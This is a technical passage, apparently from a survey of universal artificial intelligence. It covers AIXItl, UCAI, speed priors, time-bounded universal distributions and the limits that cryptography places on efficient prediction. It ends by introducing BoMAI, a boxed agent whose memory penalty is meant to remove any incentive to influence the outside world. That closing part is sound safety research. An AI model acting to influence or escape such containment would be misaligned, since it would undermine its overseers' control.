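AIXItl, whose last two letters stand for time and length, puts the limits on policies instead. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter started from the idea of monkeys at typewriters. He supposed that some program of at most $L$ bits, taking at most $T$ steps per cycle, behaves intelligently, an assumption he regards as the very basis of AI. A machine that runs every program within those limits must then run that one too, and the hard part is recognising which output to use.

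AIXItl is easy to confuse with the cut-off mixture. In AIXItl, a policy's value is still its expected reward under the universal mixture over all computable environments, however long or slow their programs. The hypothesis class has not shrunk, so any manipulative hypotheses in it still count towards the value of every policy. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a survey, however, describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only environment models up to a certain length. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that Hutter considers bounds on both environment models and policies.

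For a policy $p$ at cycle $k$, this value is

$$V_k^p = \sum_{q} 2^{-|q|}\,(r_k + \dots + r_m),$$

where $q$ runs over the environment programs that fit the history so far, and the rewards are those that $p$ would collect from $q$ up to the last cycle $m$. No program can compute it. Hutter therefore has every policy produce two outputs per cycle, an action and a number $w_k^p$, which is the policy's claim about its own value. If AIXItl simply trusted the claims, a program that printed an enormous number would win every time. To prevent this, he admits only policies for which there is a proof that they never overrate themselves, a condition he calls valid approximation:

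$$w_k^p \le V_k^p \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history.}$$

Useful policies that meet this condition exist because the value, like the Solomonoff prior, can be approximated from below. A policy can run the environment programs for a fixed number of steps, add up the weighted rewards from those that have reproduced the history, and claim the total as its value. This claim cannot exceed the true value as long as no reward is negative, an assumption AIXI itself does not need. With more steps, such claims get arbitrarily close to the best attainable value.

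Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of $P$ bits and checks whether it is a proof, in a chosen formal logic, that a particular policy never claims a higher value than it actually has. It keeps the policies for which it finds a proof, except any longer than $L$. In each cycle, it runs the remaining policies on the actual history. If a policy doesn't answer within $T$ steps, its claimed value is set to zero for that cycle, but it can still be chosen in later cycles. AIXItl then takes the action of the policy with the highest claimed value and receives the next percept. The policies keep their working memory between cycles, so they can build on earlier computations. They also receive the agent's past actions as input, because other policies will have chosen many of them.

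The following figures are invented, and scaled so that the best possible value is 1.

| Policy | True value | Claim | Proof that it never overrates itself | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | Yes | Chosen |
| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | Yes | Outbid by A |
| C | 0.20 | 0.95 | None, because it does overrate itself | Excluded |
| D | 0.70 | 0.65 | None of $P$ bits or fewer | Excluded |

The condition does its job on C. But the agent follows A, although B and D are both better policies.

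### What AIXItl is optimal at

Hutter proves that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any policy within the length and time limits that has a validity proof of at most $P$ bits. Here, one policy is "effectively" at least as intelligent as another if its claim is at least as large in every cycle and after every history. The theorem follows almost directly from the construction, since AIXItl always adopts the highest claim. Claims never exceed true value, so in each cycle, following the chosen policy from then on would be worth at least as much as the highest claim of any rival.

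This doesn't show that AIXItl gets more reward than its rivals, because it doesn't stay with the policy it has chosen. Suppose a policy worth 0.8 reports a value of 0.6 and is selected for one cycle. In the next cycle it can establish only 0.1, while another policy worth 0.2 reports 0.2. The agent switches to the second policy, though the first may still be worth 0.8. A related problem, according to Hutter, is that a policy can steer the world into a situation that only it can handle. Similarly, taking over another player's chess game in the middle is difficult, and it is usually better to change players between games. Hutter expects no great trouble where the agent's life divides into loosely connected episodes.

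The need for proofs excludes many policies. Policy B in the table acts well but can't justify its actions within the time limit. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a policy can choose well without any process of justifying its choices. He concedes, though, that the justification may not translate into a decent estimate of $V_k^p$ in any reasonable time. That seems a large concession, because a strong chess player's reasons for a move are about chess and hardly amount to a lower bound on reward averaged over every computable environment. Policies like D meet the condition, but the proof that they do is too long or can't be given in the logic. A policy can get around this by checking its own claim in every cycle and claiming zero whenever the check fails. Such a policy is easy to prove valid, since the proof only has to confirm that the checking routine works.

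The cut-off mixture excludes any program that takes too long, however short it is. An AIXItl policy can take such a program into account without running it if it can prove what the program would output. Hutter's example is the digits of π, which can be computed by short, slow programs or by long, quick ones. A policy that can prove a slow program equivalent to a quick one needs to run only the quick one.

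Each cycle takes on the order of $2^L \cdot T$ steps, with no extra factor for the tree search, because any planning takes place inside the policies. But the set-up takes about $P^2 \cdot 2^P$ steps, and $P$ has to be well above $L$, since a proof about a program must at least state the program. If $P$ were only 200 bits (25 bytes), which is far too short for a real proof of this kind, the set-up would take $6 \times 10^{64}$ steps, or $2 \times 10^{39}$ years on the computer in the earlier example. Hutter has also published a construction that removes the factor of $2^L$ but requires an even larger one-off computation.

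He expects AIXItl to behave, "in some sense", more and more like AIXI as all three limits grow. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such convergence can be shown when the value function can be approximated from below, depending on how strong the proof system is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the algorithms that approximate AIXI from below as guaranteed to improve with more computation but still impractical.

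### Environment programs that always halt

A time limit is needed because some programs never produce an answer, and a length limit is needed because nobody can finish adding up infinitely many terms. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) removes both limits. Katayama objects particularly to the length limit, because nobody knows in advance how long a description the universe needs.

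To avoid programs that never answer, he writes the hypotheses in a terminating language, such as a typed lambda calculus, in which every valid program halts. Such a language can simulate a Turing machine (the standard model of a general computer) with any time-out, so the class contains the cut-off classes for all values of $T$ and $L$.

Longer programs get geometrically smaller weights, so after enough terms, the rest of the infinite sum can barely change an action's value. In ordinary binary notation, however, a carry from a much later digit can still alter a digit that seemed settled. When adding 0.01010… to 0.00101…, for instance, the first digit may stay undecided forever. Katayama instead uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, which allows a program to output final digits one after another. His first theorem is that the agent can compute the value of any action to any precision.

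Exact ties between actions are still an obstacle to choosing the best one, as they are for AIXI. Katayama reduces each prior weight by a random fraction of at most about $2^{-64}$, so an exact tie has probability zero. The resulting agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), chooses its action in finite time with probability 1, given an ideal source of random bits.

Katayama presents UCAI as more powerful than AIXItl, but he compares it with a version of AIXItl that limits the length and running time of environment programs. He shows only that UCAI admits more environments than any mixture with such limits. The version of AIXItl that searches over policies still evaluates them against all computable environments, including some that no terminating language can express. Katayama doesn't think UCAI loses much by excluding those environments. He argues that a physical environment can imitate a general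 computer by keeping its tape from cycle to cycle, and that it is unreasonable to demand that an unlimited computation finish within one cycle.

The greater loss is in running time, for which UCAI has no fixed bound. Every program halts, but some take extremely long. Katayama lets the agent stop at a deadline and choose among the actions that are tied on the digits computed so far. He also points out that the agent skips long programs whenever short ones already separate the actions. This helps only to a limited extent, because only programs that reproduce the entire history contribute to the values. If the shortest of these has $K$ bits, their combined weight is typically near $2^{-K}$, and the agent cannot separate two actions until it has processed nearly all the shorter programs. The computation time is therefore still exponential, but in $K$ rather than $L$. *Approaches to Artificial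 General Intelligence* likewise concludes that UCAI has the same computation-time problem as AIXItl.

### A time limit set by the environment

Di Franco (2010), in *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, uses the pace of the environment to set the time limit $T$. His hypotheses are recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their output back into themselves and can in principle simulate any Turing machine. Each network runs alongside the environment and must have its prediction ready when the next percept arrives. $T$ is therefore the ratio of the network's update rate to the environment's percept rate. For example, a network that updates a thousand times a second gets a hundred updates per percept if the environment delivers ten percepts a second. The space available for the network fixes $L$. Every network has an output at all times,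 so none fails to give a prediction.

The algorithm draws a random sample of networks instead of listing every hypothesis. It favours networks whose connection strengths take few bits to specify, and reweights the sample as percepts arrive. Sampling also replaces AIXItl's proofs, so the result is an unproven statistical estimate. The saving in computation is limited because Di Franco suggests a sample size that doubles with every added parameter, and says that the sampling space grows roughly exponentially with the size of the network. He deferred all experimental results to a second part.

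### Setting $L$ and $T$

A designer of a cut-off mixture would start from the computing budget, because the length limit $L$ and the time limit $T$ both draw on it. Adding one bit to $L$ doubles the computation, as does doubling $T$. A budget of $10^{18}$ steps per cycle allows 48-bit programs with a thousand steps each, 38-bit programs with a million, or 28-bit programs with a billion. Planning ahead lowers all of these limits.

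The same environment can often be represented by a long program that runs quickly or a short one that runs slowly. RSA encryption, which Hutter uses to separate learning from computing, is an extreme case. The public key is a product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt easily. If the agent has seen a 2,048-bit key, a hypothesis can include one of the primes, which adds about 1,024 bits to the program but lets it run fast. It can instead compute the prime from the key, which adds only a few bits but takes more steps than any practical $T$ allows. A designer should therefore favour a larger $L$ if they expect the world to be full of stored facts, and a larger $T$ if they expect a few simple rules whose consequences take many steps to compute.

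Knowledge the designer already has need not count toward $L$. Hutter notes that if the agent receives background information in its first percept, the amount left to learn is roughly the length of the environment's program given that information. The designer can therefore supply a dictionary or a table of constants as data that all the hypotheses can read. A programming language suited to the domain also makes the useful programs shorter. Both approaches can require a larger $T$, because programs need time to read. If each percept has 100 bits and a program starts afresh every cycle, it can read at most 10,000 percepts of history in a million steps. Letting programs keep their memory between cycles removes this problem, but the agent must then store the state of every program.

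The loss guarantee provides a test of whether the limits are too tight. The mixture's loss can exceed that of any program within the limits by at most the program's length in bits. Suppose a forecasting rule takes 36 bits to write on the agent's machine, and over some record it has lost 50 bits less than the mixture. The rule must then be outside the class. If $L$ is 40, the rule is within the length limit, so it must exceed the time limit $T$.

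Without such a rival, the designer can get some evidence from the agent's own programs. The runs for $L = 40$ include all the runs for $L = 35$, so the agent can work out what the smaller mixture would have predicted with little extra computation. If it records how long each program took, it can do the same for a time limit of $T/2$. If the larger class predicts better by a steadily growing margin, the smaller limit was restricting the agent's predictions, and the current one probably is too. Weight concentrating on programs at or near the maximum length also suggests that $L$ is too small.

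When $T$ is too low, the agent's predictions may not get worse until many cycles have passed. Suppose the percepts are the binary digits of π. Known methods take more steps to compute later digits, so a program that has predicted perfectly for thousands of cycles will eventually exceed the time limit. Once the other programs for π have also exceeded it, the agent's loss jumps from almost nothing to about one bit per digit, the same as for fair coin flips. Programs that drop out after long success, or losses that rise as the history gets longer, therefore suggest that $T$ is too low.

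The designer can infer much less from a steady loss, since a real fair coin also causes a loss of one bit per toss, whatever the limits. A tie between the larger and smaller mixtures doesn't settle whether the limits are too low either, because the next useful program may be a hundred bits longer than anything in either of them. If the designer raises a limit, the agent has to run the newly admitted programs through the whole recorded history to give them their proper weights. After a million cycles, adding one bit to $L$ requires about a million cycles' worth of computing before the agent can use the enlarged class.

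## Giving slow programs less weight

A fixed time limit excludes every program that exceeds it, whether by one step or by a factor of a billion. Lowering a program's weight gradually as its running time grows instead keeps every program that eventually answers in the class, and nobody has to pick a limit $T$. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*.

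### Charging for time in bits

To penalise slowness, a designer needs an exchange rate between length and time. The usual one comes from Leonid Levin. If program $p$ takes $t(p,x)$ steps to print the string $x$, its Kt cost is

$$\text{Kt-cost}(p,x) = |p| + \log_2 t(p,x).$$

One extra bit of length raises a program's Kt score as much as doubling its running time. A 30-bit program that runs for $2^{20}$ steps has a score of 50, and so does a 40-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps. This trade-off reflects the work of a brute-force search. Trying every program of length $|p|$ for $t$ steps each takes about $2^{|p|} \cdot t$ steps, so the Kt score is roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find a program this way.

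The FAST algorithm organises that search into phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 50, the 30-bit program runs for $2^{20}$ steps and the 40-bit program for $2^{10}$, which is enough for both to finish. In general, a program prints $x$ in phase $i$ if its Kt cost is at most $i$.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He argues in *The New AI* that if a machine generates our data deterministically, it presumably has limited resources, so data that take a long time to compute should be rare. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of everything that cannot be computed within time $t$ should be inversely proportional to $t$. Each phase of FAST takes about twice the resources of the previous phase, so it should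 get half the previous phase's probability.

The postulate is a guess about how the world works. Someone who thinks physics is fundamentally random, or that nothing is economising on computation, has little reason to accept it. A designer can still use the prior, because its guarantees don't depend on the postulate.

### Two priors that disagree

Schmidhuber's speed prior follows the phases directly. Write $p \to_i x$ if $p$ prints $x$ in phase $i$. Then

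$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The formula corresponds to choosing phase $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, spelling out a program with coin flips and running it for as long as the phase allows. The program's length enters twice. The coin flips produce $p$ with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and the chance of a phase late enough to give $p$ its $t$ steps is about $2^{-|p|}/t$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor,

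$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum is over all programs that print $x$. They also introduce a variant that charges exactly the Kt cost:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-\text{Kt-cost}(p,x)} = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The extra factor of 2 in the exponent can reverse a ranking. Suppose programs A and B both print the agent's history.

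| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 100 | 180 |
| Running time in steps | $10^{30}$ | 1,000 |
| Base-2 logarithm of running time | 99.7 | 10.0 |
| Total cost under the Solomonoff prior | 100 | 180 |
| Total cost under $S_{Kt}$ | 199.7 | 190.0 |
| Total cost under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | 299.7 | 370.0 |

Each bit of penalty halves a program's weight. $S_{Kt}$ favours B by about 10 bits, so B gets roughly 830 times the weight of A. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ favours A by about 70 bits, nearly as much as the Solomonoff prior, which favours it by 80. On a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, A would need 32,000 years, and B would finish at once. The original speed prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, can therefore give more weight to a program that is slower by 27 orders of magnitude. This happens because shortening a program by one bit makes up for a fourfold increase in running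 time under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but only a doubling under $S_{Kt}$.

Even $S_{Kt}$ penalizes slow programs fairly mildly. A program might simulate a whole universe from its beginning, and the penalty for its $10^{30}$ steps would be only about 100 bits. Whether a penalty of this size suppresses manipulative hypotheses is a separate question. The penalty also depends on total running time rather than the time used in each cycle. A program that spends $10^{12}$ steps on one long calculation and answers quickly afterward receives a single penalty of about 40 bits for the calculation. The cut-off mixture would exclude this program if the limit were a million steps per cycle.

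A gradual penalty also makes the choice of machine matter less. Bushnaq expects a change of machine to slow a program by a factor of about $\log_2 t$. That slowdown can push a program near a fixed limit out of the class, whereas a gradual penalty on A would rise by about 7 bits.

### What they guarantee

Filan and colleagues prove a version of Schmidhuber's postulate for $S_{Kt}$, showing that the strings that no program can compute within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$. This total counts only the shortest such strings, because any continuation of one is at least as hard to compute. Every program for such a string takes more than $t$ steps, so the formula divides its weight by more than $t$, and the weights add up to at most 1 before the division. Schmidhuber had already shown that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has the corresponding property.

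Both priors also concentrate on fast programs in the long run. Suppose that a program $p$ prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence within $f(n)$ steps, and that $g(n)$ grows faster than $f(n)$. As $n$ increases, programs that take longer than $g(n)$ steps contribute a vanishing share of the sequence's probability. The proof for $S_{Kt}$ bounds the contribution of the slow programs, relative to that of $p$, by

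$$\frac{f(n)}{g(n)} \cdot 2^{|p|}.$$

However, the bound can take a very long time to have any effect. If $p$ has 100 bits, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = n^2$, the bound is $2^{100}/n$, which restricts nothing until the agent has seen more than $10^{30}$ symbols. The theorem therefore allows slow programs to have most of the weight throughout any realistic lifetime.

The guarantee on log loss is more useful. If a program $p$ prints a deterministic sequence, it supplies one term of the sum for $S_{Kt}$, so the total loss on the first $n$ symbols is at most

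$$|p| + \log_2 t(n),$$

where $t(n)$ is the time $p$ takes to print them. Suppose $p$ has 100 bits and takes $n^2$ steps. After a million symbols the bound is 140 bits, and after a billion it is 160, whereas the bound for the Solomonoff prior would be 100 bits forever. This is a small price for not having to set a time limit. A program for the digits of π, which eventually drops out of the cut-off mixture, stays in the class here. If it takes about $n^2$ steps, its cost rises by 2 bits each time the number of digits doubles.

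The bound stops being useful for sequences that take exponential time to compute. If $p$ needs $2^n$ steps for $n$ symbols, the time penalty is $n$ bits, or one bit per symbol, and an agent that treated the sequence as coin flips would do as well. If the running time grows subexponentially, for example as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, the average loss per symbol still shrinks to zero.

The main theorem for $S_{Kt}$ extends the guarantee to random environments, on the condition that they are estimable in polynomial time. This means that some algorithm can calculate the environment's probability for any string, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1. Write $L_\mu$ for the expected total loss over $n$ steps of a predictor that knows the environment, and $L_S$ for that of a predictor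 that uses $S_{Kt}$. Then

$$L_S - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

The notation $O(\log n)$ means that $D_n$ grows at most in proportion to $\log n$, by a factor that depends on the environment. For an environment without randomness, $L_\mu$ is zero, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. A noisy example is a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, with an illustrative value of 50 for $D_n$. The informed predictor always predicts heads and makes about 300,000 errors. By the bound, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor makes at most about 7,850 more, which is under 1 per cent of the tosses. These results are for sequences that the predictions don't affect, so they don't directly cover an agent whose actions change what happens.

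The same proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, because $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts program length twice. In a random environment, a program for a particular string has to describe the environment and then specify which of the possible outcomes occurred. Specifying an outcome of probability $\mu(x)$ takes about $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ bits. $S_{Kt}$ counts these bits once, which gives the string a weight near $\mu(x)$, apart from the time penalty, while $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts them twice and gives it about $\mu(x)^2$. For a fair coin, the resulting bound on extra loss grows by one bit per toss, so it guarantees nothing.

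Filan and colleagues suspect that their theorem is false for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ but leave the question open. If the squared probabilities are close to the real weights, a predictor based on $S_{\text{Fast}}$ would be overconfident. For the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, squaring turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09, so the predictor would give heads a probability of about 84 per cent. Deterministic sequences don't have this problem, because only the bits of one fixed program are counted twice. If such a sequence is computable in polynomial time, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ also makes at most logarithmically many errors.

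### The time it takes to compute them

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both priors can be computed to any desired accuracy. The computation runs phases of FAST, adds up their contributions to $S(x)$, and stops once later phases can no longer add much. It reaches that point much sooner for one prior than for the other.

Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, everything after phase $k$ adds at most $2^{-k}$. A string of $n$ bits has weight at least about $2^{-2n}$, so somewhat more than $2n$ phases are enough. Under $S_{Kt}$, the possible remainder shrinks only as $2/(k+1)$, because there could be $2^{k+1}$ quick programs of $k+1$ bits, each with a small contribution. Getting the remainder below $2^{-n}$ takes on the order of $2^n$ phases, and each phase doubles the work. For a string of 20 bits, ignoring smaller factors, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ needs about 40 phases and $10^{14}$ steps, while $S_{Kt}$ needs about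 a million phases and a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits.

These are upper limits, and a cleverer method might do better. But a version of Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no method can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If one could, it would be possible to compute, also in polynomial time, a sequence on which the approximation errs at every step. The loss guarantee allows only logarithmically many errors on such sequences. The proof needs no unproven assumption. Filan and colleagues could not close the wide gap between this lower limit, "more than polynomial", and the upper limits.

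| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | Logarithmic number of errors | Logarithmic number of errors |
| Random environments estimable in polynomial time | Loss bound with a $\log n$ term | Open |
| Time to approximate, for any string | At most doubly exponential, not polynomial | At most exponential, not polynomial |
| Time to predict a sequence computable in polynomial time | At most exponential | Polynomial |

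The polynomial time in the last row is impractical. The number of steps is polynomial in the length of the sequence, but it also contains a factor of $2^{2|p|}$, where $p$ is the program that generates the sequence. For a 40-bit program, that factor is $2^{80}$. On the computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, this takes 14 days for every step of the program. Finding the program takes only about $2^{40}$ steps for each step of the program. The rest of the time is spent making sure that the programs not yet run would add little. The cut-off mixture avoids this work because it never considers those programs.

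In 1989, Vladimir Vovk described a predictor that runs in polynomial time if the designer fixes certain limits in advance. It covers only environments whose programs run within a chosen polynomial time limit and read a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the length of the data. There are only polynomially many strings that short, which makes an efficient method plausible. Filan and colleagues point out that this predictor doesn't cover environments that need slightly more time than the chosen polynomial allows, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial at once.

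### Little prospect of further compression

The choice of prior also affects how much an agent should expect to gain from more computation. The shortest program that prints a given string within $r$ steps sometimes gets shorter as $r$ grows, because the extra time allows a shorter program to finish. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask how much further this length is likely to drop, given its values up to some $r$ and a prior from which the string is drawn.

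Under the Solomonoff prior, the probability of another drop shrinks exponentially with the distance from the last one, but more drops remain a real possibility soon after one occurs. Under Schmidhuber's version of the speed prior, both the probability of another drop and the expected further compression are approximately zero. An agent with that prior would treat the shortest program it has found so far as final.

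The time scale in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorem explains much of this. They measure time with the Busy Beaver function, the largest number of steps that a halting program of $k$ bits can run, so that their result doesn't depend on any particular machine. This function grows faster than any computable function. On this scale, the next drop may be so far ahead that dividing by the running time leaves the slower program almost no weight. They acknowledge that the result is partly an artefact of these extreme times.

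They also ran experiments at realistic speeds, with all programs up to a certain length in three simple systems that can each carry out any computation. One rewrites strings of letters (about 120 million programs), another updates a row of cells by a fixed rule called Rule 110 (34 million), and the last is Brainfuck, a minimal programming language (2.3 billion). No program ran for more than 100,000 steps. The speed prior lowered the expected further compression much less than in the theory. It differed less from the Solomonoff prior for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly, than for the other two systems. A mild effect makes sense because the time penalty for 100,000 steps is at most 17 bits. An agent with a speed prior can therefore still expect to discover a shorter explanation that takes only a few doublings of computing time, but not one that takes an astronomical amount.

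### Short, fast and impossible to find

Penalizing slow programs makes sense if they are the reason prediction takes so much computation. But an agent may also fail to predict a sequence that a short, fast program can generate. To isolate this difficulty, it helps to fix a time limit $t$ and ask how hard it is to predict the output of programs that run within it.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, do this with the time-bounded universal distribution. Feed a universal machine $U$ with $t$ random bits, let it run for $t$ steps, and see what it prints. In simplified notation, the probability of the string $y$ is

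$$Q_t(y) = \Pr_{w \in \{0,1\}^t}\bigl[\,U \text{ prints } y \text{ on input } w \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\bigr].$$

A program $p$ that finishes in time has a weight of about $2^{-|p|}$, as in the cut-off mixture, and any other program has weight zero. Drawing a string from $Q_t$ takes only $t$ coin flips and $t$ steps. Predicting is harder, because the agent needs a draw that begins with everything it has seen so far. It could keep drawing until one matches, but if the shortest program that produces its history in time has 100 bits, it should expect to need about $2^{100}$ draws.

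Whether a much better method exists depends on cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long stream of bits. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the stream from fair coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Most cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

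Suppose the environment prints the output of such a generator. Let the generator's code be 1,000 bits long and its key 128 bits, and let each binary symbol take 1,000 steps to compute. The whole hypothesis is then 1,128 bits long and prints a million symbols in $10^9$ steps, so its Kt value is about 1,158. The loss guarantee implies that an agent that could compute $S_{Kt}$ exactly would lose at most 1,158 bits on all million symbols. An efficient learner loses about a million bits, one per symbol. If it did noticeably better, its success would distinguish the stream from coin flips, and the generator would not be pseudorandom. Trying every key would work, but even at one step per key it would take about ten trillion years.

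This doesn't contradict the theorem that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes only polynomial time to predict any sequence that is computable in polynomial time, because the key is part of $p$ and so contributes to the factor of $2^{2|p|}$. For any one key, this factor is a constant, but it is too large for any computer to work through.

The result is stronger than the earlier proof in that the generator's output defeats all efficient learners. The sequence in the earlier proof is built to defeat one particular fast approximation of $S_{Kt}$, and another predictor might handle it easily. But the result is weaker in that it holds only if pseudorandom generators exist.

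A penalty on length or running time cannot single out programs that contain a 128-bit key, because they receive the same penalty as programs that contain 128 bits of ordinary facts about the world. Any penalty heavy enough to exclude the first kind would also exclude the second. Penalising slow programs therefore makes the ideal prior computable but does not make the search for good hypotheses efficient.

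Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a predictor should do nearly as well as any method accessible to its user, and they count a method that needs a specific random seed as inaccessible. On that view, losing to somebody who holds the key should not count against a learner. This seems a fair standard for comparing learners, but an agent may still have to deal with a computer that contains the key, and its predictions about that computer will be poor.

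### Prediction when compressible strings are easy to recognise

Goldberg and colleagues report an answer to the converse question of what would make universal prediction efficient. It comes from meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to measure an object's complexity. A typical problem is to decide whether a string has a short program that prints it quickly.

In the prediction task they consider, an unknown program of $s$ bits, which may use random bits, emits $m$ blocks of $n$ bits each within $t$ steps. The predictor succeeds on a block if it gives every possible event a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and it may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of the blocks. The theorem assumes an efficient randomised algorithm that distinguishes strings with a short, fast program from strings that have no comparably short program at any speed. If there is one, prediction is possible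 in time polynomial in all these quantities and in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, provided that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$m \ge n^2 \cdot s \cdot \varepsilon^{-6} \cdot \delta^{-5}.$$

For single bits from a 1,000-bit source, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, that comes to $10^{14}$ observations. Solomonoff's method, which has no time limit, needs on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations, or about a million here. No one yet knows whether an efficient predictor can work with that few.

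The method works by keeping down a quantity called computational depth. Let $z$ be data that programs may read as input, let $Q_{t,z}$ be the time-bounded distribution for programs with that input, and let $K(y \mid z)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ from $z$ at any speed. The depth of $y$ is

$$\text{cd}^t(y \mid z) = -\log_2 Q_{t,z}(y) - K(y \mid z).$$

The depth of $y$ is the number of bits that the time limit adds to its description. If a slow 100-bit program prints $y$ but programs within the time limit need about 1,000 bits, the depth is about 900. Earlier work showed how to sample continuations of $y$ in time exponential in its depth. The depth of the agent's whole history can be of the order of $s$, so sampling would take around $2^{1000}$ steps for a 1,000-bit source.

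Dividing the history into long stretches avoids this. The programs receive all the finished stretches as input and only have to continue the current one. Under the theorem's assumption, the depths of the stretches, each given the ones before it, add up to little more than the depth of the whole history, plus about $\log t$ per stretch. For example, a depth of 1,000 bits spread over 100 stretches averages 10 bits per stretch, which makes the time for a typical stretch manageable.

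However, the stretches can't be too short. Treating earlier data as input makes prediction less accurate, by up to about $\log t$ bits per stretch. This loss is small per symbol over a long stretch, but if every symbol were its own stretch, it could be too large for useful prediction.

The assumption is very strong, because an algorithm of the required kind would break every pseudorandom generator. It would distinguish the output of the generator in the example, which has a program of 1,128 bits, from a million coin flips, which almost certainly have no program anywhere near that short. The theorem therefore gives little hope for an efficient universal predictor if cryptography is secure. Goldberg and colleagues note, though, that many of the same techniques apply to narrower learning tasks, which are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

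### Learning labels without predicting the data

An agent may not need to predict everything it sees. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a series of data points and has to predict only a label for each, such as whether a message is spam. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the points, which can depend on each other in any way. The labels follow a fixed rule, which belongs to a class that the learner knows.

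The VC dimension $d$ measures the size of this class. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold, no below it" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single point either way but can't label the lower of two points yes and the higher one no.

Their learner uses a time-bounded universal distribution to simulate the unknown process. It draws sample points from the simulator, lists every way that rules in the class could label them, and fits one candidate rule to each labeling. The number of candidates stays manageable if $d$ is small. For example, 1,000 sample points with $d = 2$ give at most about 500,000 labelings. The learner then predicts the labels of the real data with a weighted random choice among the candidates and lowers the weight of those that err. It never needs a simulated sequence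 that continues the real one, so it avoids the step that cryptography makes hard. It can predict the labels even if the data points come from a pseudorandom generator.

Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that generates the data within the time limit. Over $T$ rounds (here $T$ is not a time limit), the expected number of errors is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$d \log T + d \cdot 2^{K + 2\log_2 K}.$$

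The running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and in the time limit, given a subroutine that fits rules to labelled examples. The number of errors stays below a fixed multiple of $\log T$ plus a constant. But the constant grows exponentially with $K$, roughly because only one in $2^K$ draws from the simulator comes from the right process. If the process has a 20-bit program and $d = 1$, the constant is about 400 million, so the bound is trivial until the learner has seen more examples than that. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm that makes at most about $d \log T + dK$ errors, but its running time is exponential in $T$.

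The labelling rule must belong to the learner's class. Otherwise, any learner that only draws complete sequences from a simulator can provably be forced to make more errors than the best rule in the class, and the excess is a constant fraction of all rounds. This holds even for threshold rules and a perfect simulator.

A learner that could draw continuations of the real data would need only polynomial time, and would make on the order of $\sqrt{dT(1+K)}$ extra errors whether or not the class contained the true rule. With $d = 1$, a million rounds and a 100-bit process, that is about 10,000 extra errors, compared with a constant above $10^{34}$ in the other guarantee. But drawing continuations is infeasible for the universal simulator if one-way functions exist. Voitovych and colleagues show that it is feasible for some narrower families of processes, such as systems that evolve by an unknown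 linear rule with random noise.

Their results don't carry over directly to a universal agent. In their setting, the process generates all the data before the first prediction, and the labeling rule never changes in response to what the learner does. But an agent's percepts depend on its actions, and the rewards it has to predict may depend on other agents that respond to it.

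## Charging hypotheses for memory

The speed priors penalize hypotheses for running time mainly so that a computer can approximate the priors. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead penalize hypotheses for working memory, for safety. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room, and the penalty is meant to keep it from acquiring a reason to influence the outside world. BoMAI is as far from practical as AIXI, but it is the fullest attempt to get a safety guarantee from a penalty in the prior, and its designers ran a small experiment on the main assumption.

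### An agent in a sealed room

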